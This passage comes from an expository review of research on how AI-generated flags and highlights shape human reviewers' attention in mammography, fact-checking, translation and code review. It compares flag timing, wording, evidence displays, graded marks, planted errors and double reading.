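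Du-Crow and colleagues object that showing marks only after a first review gives readers a safety net. In their study, readers covered less of an image when they knew that marks would follow. Kunar argues that her results suggest otherwise, but neither of her experiments had a group without marks. Both findings can be true, since readers may search less carefully than they would if no marks were coming and still do better than readers who see the marks immediately. The US Food and Drug Administration already requires radiologists to look at the image without marks first, so the size of the safety-net effect matters in practice.

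There is less evidence on text and code. Jain and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and others in which people relied less on a machine's advice if they had to decide before seeing it. Teachers in the *EduPanel* experiment also recorded their own scores first, but still clearly disagreed with only about half of the model's falsely generous scores. Tufano and colleagues recommended that code reviewers do their own review before seeing the machine's, but did not test this.

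### A trial with software developers

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared flags offered up front with help on request at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Ten developers each reviewed two real code changes. For one change, the assistant opened with a summary and a list of possible problems, and for the other it responded only when asked. The researchers designed the on-request version partly in response to Tufano and colleagues, hoping that developers would examine all the code without relying on the assistant's first hints.

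Developers generally preferred the up-front review, especially for large changes and code they didn't know. Several would choose the silent version for familiar code. This is awkward because reviewers of unfamiliar code are probably also the least able to notice what the assistant missed. The trial recorded opinions and did not count errors found, so it can't show which version led to better reviews.

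One developer worried that the assistant's suggestions would take up so much attention that other problems would go unnoticed. The developer proposed reading a summary of what the code does first, then looking for problems unaided, and only then asking the assistant whether there were any more. A summary without flags would give reviewers the context that developers liked in the up-front version, with less risk of steering them to particular lines.

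Another developer thought the assistant would be more useful to authors before the review. Authors could then fix the flagged errors, and reviewers would see no flags that could narrow their attention. But the remaining errors would be rarer and probably harder to find, and people searching mammograms missed a larger share of cancers when cancers were rare.

### Wording

A tool can flag something as wrong or only as possibly wrong, and it can also mark the rest of the material as sound. Patterson and Kunar tested these choices in four experiments with a total of 152 volunteers. Each volunteer searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer. The software displayed its result in a message beside the image instead of drawing a box on it. It correctly reported 20 of the 30 cancers and wrongly reported cancer in a third of the cancer-free images.

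In two of the experiments, a message appeared only when the software suspected a cancer. It read "Cancer Present" in one experiment and "Cancer Likely" in the other. In the remaining two, every image had a message, and images without a suspected cancer were marked "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

Volunteers missed more cancers when every image had a message, and they did not raise fewer false alarms. When the software missed a cancer, they were less willing to report it if a message said the image was clear than if there was no message. This is good evidence against marking material as safe. The translation display that coloured probably correct words green may have had the same drawback, and a code-review tool that gives a file a green tick may have it too.

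The choice between definite and tentative wording is harder. "Cancer Present", shown only on suspicious images, led to the fewest misses overall. The difference in misses between reported and unreported cancers was smaller with "Cancer Likely". This could be because tentative wording reduces narrowing, or because it makes the true flags less useful. In the experiment where "Cancer Likely" appeared only on suspicious images, volunteers missed more of the cancers that had the message than of those that didn't, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain.

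None of the four experiments had a group without messages, so they can't show how much any wording narrowed people's search. Each wording also had its own group of about 38 people. Still, the results don't support softening every flag to keep reviewers alert. It may be better to word each flag firmly and warn reviewers strongly that the tool misses errors, since Kunar and Watson found that a strong warning reduced over-reliance. Neither study tested that combination.

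### Evidence instead of verdicts

When a tool flags a doubtful date, it can show the editor a passage from a source, mark the date as wrong, or do both. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment compared nine such displays with a no-assistance condition, using a separate group of about 70 people for each. The next table shows how six of the displays affected accuracy on the 280 sentences where the assistant had low confidence.

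| What people saw | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Search results and quoted evidence | helped | no clear effect |
| Verdict only | helped | no clear effect |
| Verdict and confidence score | helped | harmed |
| Verdict, evidence and reasoning | helped most | harmed |
| Two opposing cases, each with its own verdict | no clear effect | no clear effect |

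Quoted evidence with search results was the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3 percent. When the assistant was correct, people gained 8 points with this display, compared with roughly 14 with the assistant's full reasoning. But when the assistant was wrong, its full reasoning lowered accuracy enough to roughly cancel out that gain.

Showing people the assistant's confidence score did not prevent over-reliance. The scores were fairly accurate, so a low one should have made people careful, and the researchers had also warned them in several places that the verdict could be wrong. Showing an argument for each verdict did prevent over-reliance but gave no measurable help, perhaps because people ignored the arguments.

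The best display also changed with practice. In a later round, unaided accuracy among people from the same pool had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent on the full set of 1,918 sentences. Quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference to the low-confidence sentences, while the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate than no help. A plausible reason is that people with better judgement lose more accuracy when they follow a fallible assistant. A display that works well for new reviewers should therefore be tested again once they are experienced.

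People judged one sentence at a time, so these results concern commission errors. They don't show whether a verdict on one sentence makes readers neglect the next. But presenting evidence instead of a verdict seems the safer default for a flag, because the reader still has to reach a conclusion.

Jain and colleagues also tried dividing the work. The machine's rating stood wherever its confidence was above 62 percent, and people judged only the other 280 sentences. Accuracy over all 1,918 was 87.7 percent for the machine alone, 89.3 percent with people working unaided on the doubtful sentences, and 91.3 percent when those people also saw the evidence. (These figures use the majority verdict of several people per sentence.)

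This arrangement deliberately limits what people review, since nobody reads the sentences the machine classifies with high confidence. The published averages imply that the machine was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it kept, and that about 43 errors remained among the 280 that people judged with evidence. Around three quarters of the remaining errors were therefore in sentences that no person had checked. A better display could not have helped people catch those errors, because they never saw the sentences. Even if they had, they would have missed some of the errors, since they were less accurate than the machine on such sentences overall.

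The gain from dividing work this way may also be smaller on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgements raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on just 8.9 percent of items.

### Errors that a highlight cannot mark

A highlight can only mark text that exists, so it can't point to a missing paragraph or a missing line of code. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, which tested highlights on programs written by Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Thirty programmers each had up to ten minutes to correct each of three short programs. For each programmer, one program had no highlights, one had highlights where the model had assigned a low probability to its own output,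 and one had highlights on code that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed. The pairing of highlight types with programs varied between programmers.

One program was meant to convert numbers to base 7 but added a stray zero to every result. The highlights based on earlier edits covered only that zero. Deleting the zero was enough to pass the tests the researchers supplied, but the program still failed on a special case it had no code for. Three of the nine programmers who saw these highlights submitted the program without adding that code. So did three of ten with probability-based highlights and two of eleven with no highlights.

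The omission was therefore about as common without highlights, so the experiment doesn't show that highlights caused it. Programmers who left out the code submitted sooner with the edit-based highlights, after an average of 6.8 minutes, compared with 7.5 minutes without highlights. This is consistent with reviewers fixing the highlighted error and assuming they were done, but the averages come from only three people with the highlights and two without. In interviews, several participants said they took a lack of highlights to mean that the code was correct.

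Their edits allow a better test of narrowing. With the edit-based highlights, programmers changed 13 percent of the unhighlighted code. Vasconcelos and colleagues compare this with the 21 percent of all code that programmers changed without highlights, and the difference is statistically significant. But the 21 percent includes the error-prone code that the highlights would have covered, so a fair comparison would use the same code in both conditions.

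| | Changed without highlights | Changed with edit-based highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Code that the highlights covered | 47% | 65% |
| The rest of the code | about 13% | 13% |

The figure of about 13 percent without highlights is a rough estimate from the published averages, which imply that the highlights covered 23 percent of the code. By this estimate, highlights led programmers to change more of the highlighted code and no less of the rest, although edits don't show how carefully they read the code.

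The two kinds of highlight covered almost the same number of characters, so the experiment also shows how much their placement matters. Programmers finished in an average of 8.6 minutes with the edit-based highlights and 9.6 minutes with the probability-based ones. The probability-based highlights often marked variable names and other places where the model had several good options, and they had no clear benefit over unhighlighted code.

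However, if programmers regularly overlook a certain kind of bug, they don't edit it, and a model trained on their edits won't highlight it. Such a tool would be most likely to miss the errors that reviewers most need help finding. The highlights in this study also came from earlier edits to the same programs used in the experiment, so a general tool would probably be less accurate.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest using notes in the margin, or faint text in the gap itself, to show where something seems to be missing. A written critique can also describe an omission. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, most of the extra criticisms that people made with machine help were about something a summary had left out. A tool that can only highlight should at least carry a warning that it can't detect missing material.

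### Fewer flags and graded flags

Showing fewer flags saves reviewers time and reduces commission errors, but it usually also lowers coverage. The programmers in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study didn't want too many highlights. One disliked the idea of "a sea of color" but also expected to assume that unhighlighted code was fine. With fewer highlights, that programmer could wrongly trust more of the code. Ramírez and colleagues varied how often highlights on text were useful, and Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how the software chose them, but neither study varied the number of highlights while holding their accuracy constant. Their results are better evidence for making flags more accurate than for simply removing some.

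Graded flags show how suspicious each place is, usually through stronger or weaker colour. Many of the programmers liked them because they would help them decide where to look first, but almost all rejected exact percentages. The red underlining in Vertanen and Kristensson's transcripts and the shading in Villavicencio and colleagues' medical answers were both graded. But both studies compared graded marks with unmarked text, so they don't show whether graded marks work better than on-or-off ones.

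For medical images, Patterson and Kunar cite a 2017 paper by Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe whose title states that graded information can be more effective than on-or-off marks. Even if that is right, a faint mark may have a different effect in a document. A searcher can inspect a faintly marked spot on an image in a moment, but an editor may need several minutes to check a claim marked the same way and could decide it isn't worth the effort.

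The evidence on code consists of opinions. For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues worked with 17 practitioners to design a tool for reviewing large AI-written changes. The tool rates the risk of each file and each line, partly by how rarely it has changed, and shows a second AI's assessment as red, yellow and green lights. Nobody used the tool to look for bugs, but 43 practitioners watched an animated demonstration, and 63 percent of them expected the tool to reduce the overall effort of review. About a third of the 43 had taken part in the earlier workshops, which may have made them more favourable.

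A reduction in effort is also ambiguous, because reviewers could be skipping code with a green light. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues stress that the interface must present the AI's assessments as probabilities, not authoritative judgements. Patterson and Kunar's results suggest going further and leaving out the green lights.

### Hidden errors in unflagged text

A manager can plant errors in unflagged passages and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. This should discourage reviewers from assuming that unflagged text is sound, and it lets the manager measure directly how many such errors they catch.

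Zouhar and colleagues' translation experiment used hidden errors of this kind as attention checks, but every evaluator had them throughout, so the results can't show whether they kept anyone alert. Tufano and colleagues, and separately Spadini and colleagues, used the bugs in their code review experiments to score reviewers, not to train them.

Planting errors to check whether reviewers are paying attention makes more work. Zouhar and colleagues planted 12 for every 100 segments, which gave each evaluator noticeably more to read. Subtle errors take skill to write, and obvious ones, though easy to produce, only catch people who aren't reading at all. In a live document or program, someone also has to remove every planted error that reviewers miss, or the check will introduce mistakes.

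### Required reading of unflagged passages

A tool can assign some unflagged passages at random and ask for a judgement on each, instead of planting errors. Because the choice is random, the results also give an estimate of how many errors the flags have missed. Suppose an editor closely reads 40 of a report's 200 unflagged passages and finds three errors. If close reading catches about half of all errors, the 40 passages probably contained six, and all 200 contain about 30. That estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three errors, but if it were much higher than expected, the editor would have a clear reason to read the rest.

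In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment on text, evaluators had to score every segment, and they added marks to some that the machine had left blank. Requiring reviewers to read everything can therefore turn up errors the machine missed. But all the evaluators had this requirement, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. In the code-review experiment with GPT-4, developers decided how to read each program, so it gives no evidence on the effect of telling reviewers what to read.

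Assigning passages to reviewers doesn't guarantee that they read them carefully. A reviewer can open a passage, wait a few seconds and approve it. Reviewers may also miss errors that involve two distant passages, unless the tool assigns both.

### A second reviewer without flags

The most expensive option is to have someone else review the same material without seeing the flags. If two reviewers miss errors independently, the chance that at least one of them finds an unflagged error is

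1 − (1 − u)(1 − bU)

where u is the detection rate with flags and bU the rate without them. The invented figures used earlier to illustrate the net-change formula show the advantage. Reviewers there found 90 percent of flagged errors and 30 percent of unflagged ones with flags, and half of each kind without them.

| Errors found by at least one reviewer | Flagged errors | Unflagged errors | All errors at 60% coverage |
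|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers see flags | 99% | 51% | 80% |
| One sees flags, one doesn't | 95% | 65% | 83% |
| Neither sees flags | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The mixed pair does best because one reviewer uses the flags and the other, working without them, catches some of the errors the first misses while focusing on the flags. Real pairs will find fewer errors than these figures suggest, since errors that are hard for one person to find are usually hard for another.

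Medicine has long used double reading, which is standard for mammograms in Britain and most other European countries. Kunar reports that two people miss fewer rare cancers than one, whether they search together or separately. On text, Jain and colleagues found that the majority verdict of several unaided people was right for 80.6 percent of sentences, compared with 75.1 percent for individuals. These results support using more than one reader, but neither comes from pairs in which only one reader saw flags.

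In code review, adding a second developer who has not seen the machine's list should restore some of the variety that Tufano and colleagues found missing when everyone started from GPT-4's comments. The extra work is hard to justify for routine changes, since the tool was meant to reduce the reviewers' load.

A version that needs less human reading uses the machine as the second reader. Patterson and Kunar describe work by Ng and colleagues on breast screening in which a person and an AI read each case separately, and another person decides when they disagree. The first reader doesn't see the machine's marks, so the marks can't draw their search. But if the reader knows that a machine is also checking, Du-Crow and colleagues' objection still applies. An error that both the first reader and the machine miss also never reaches the third reader.
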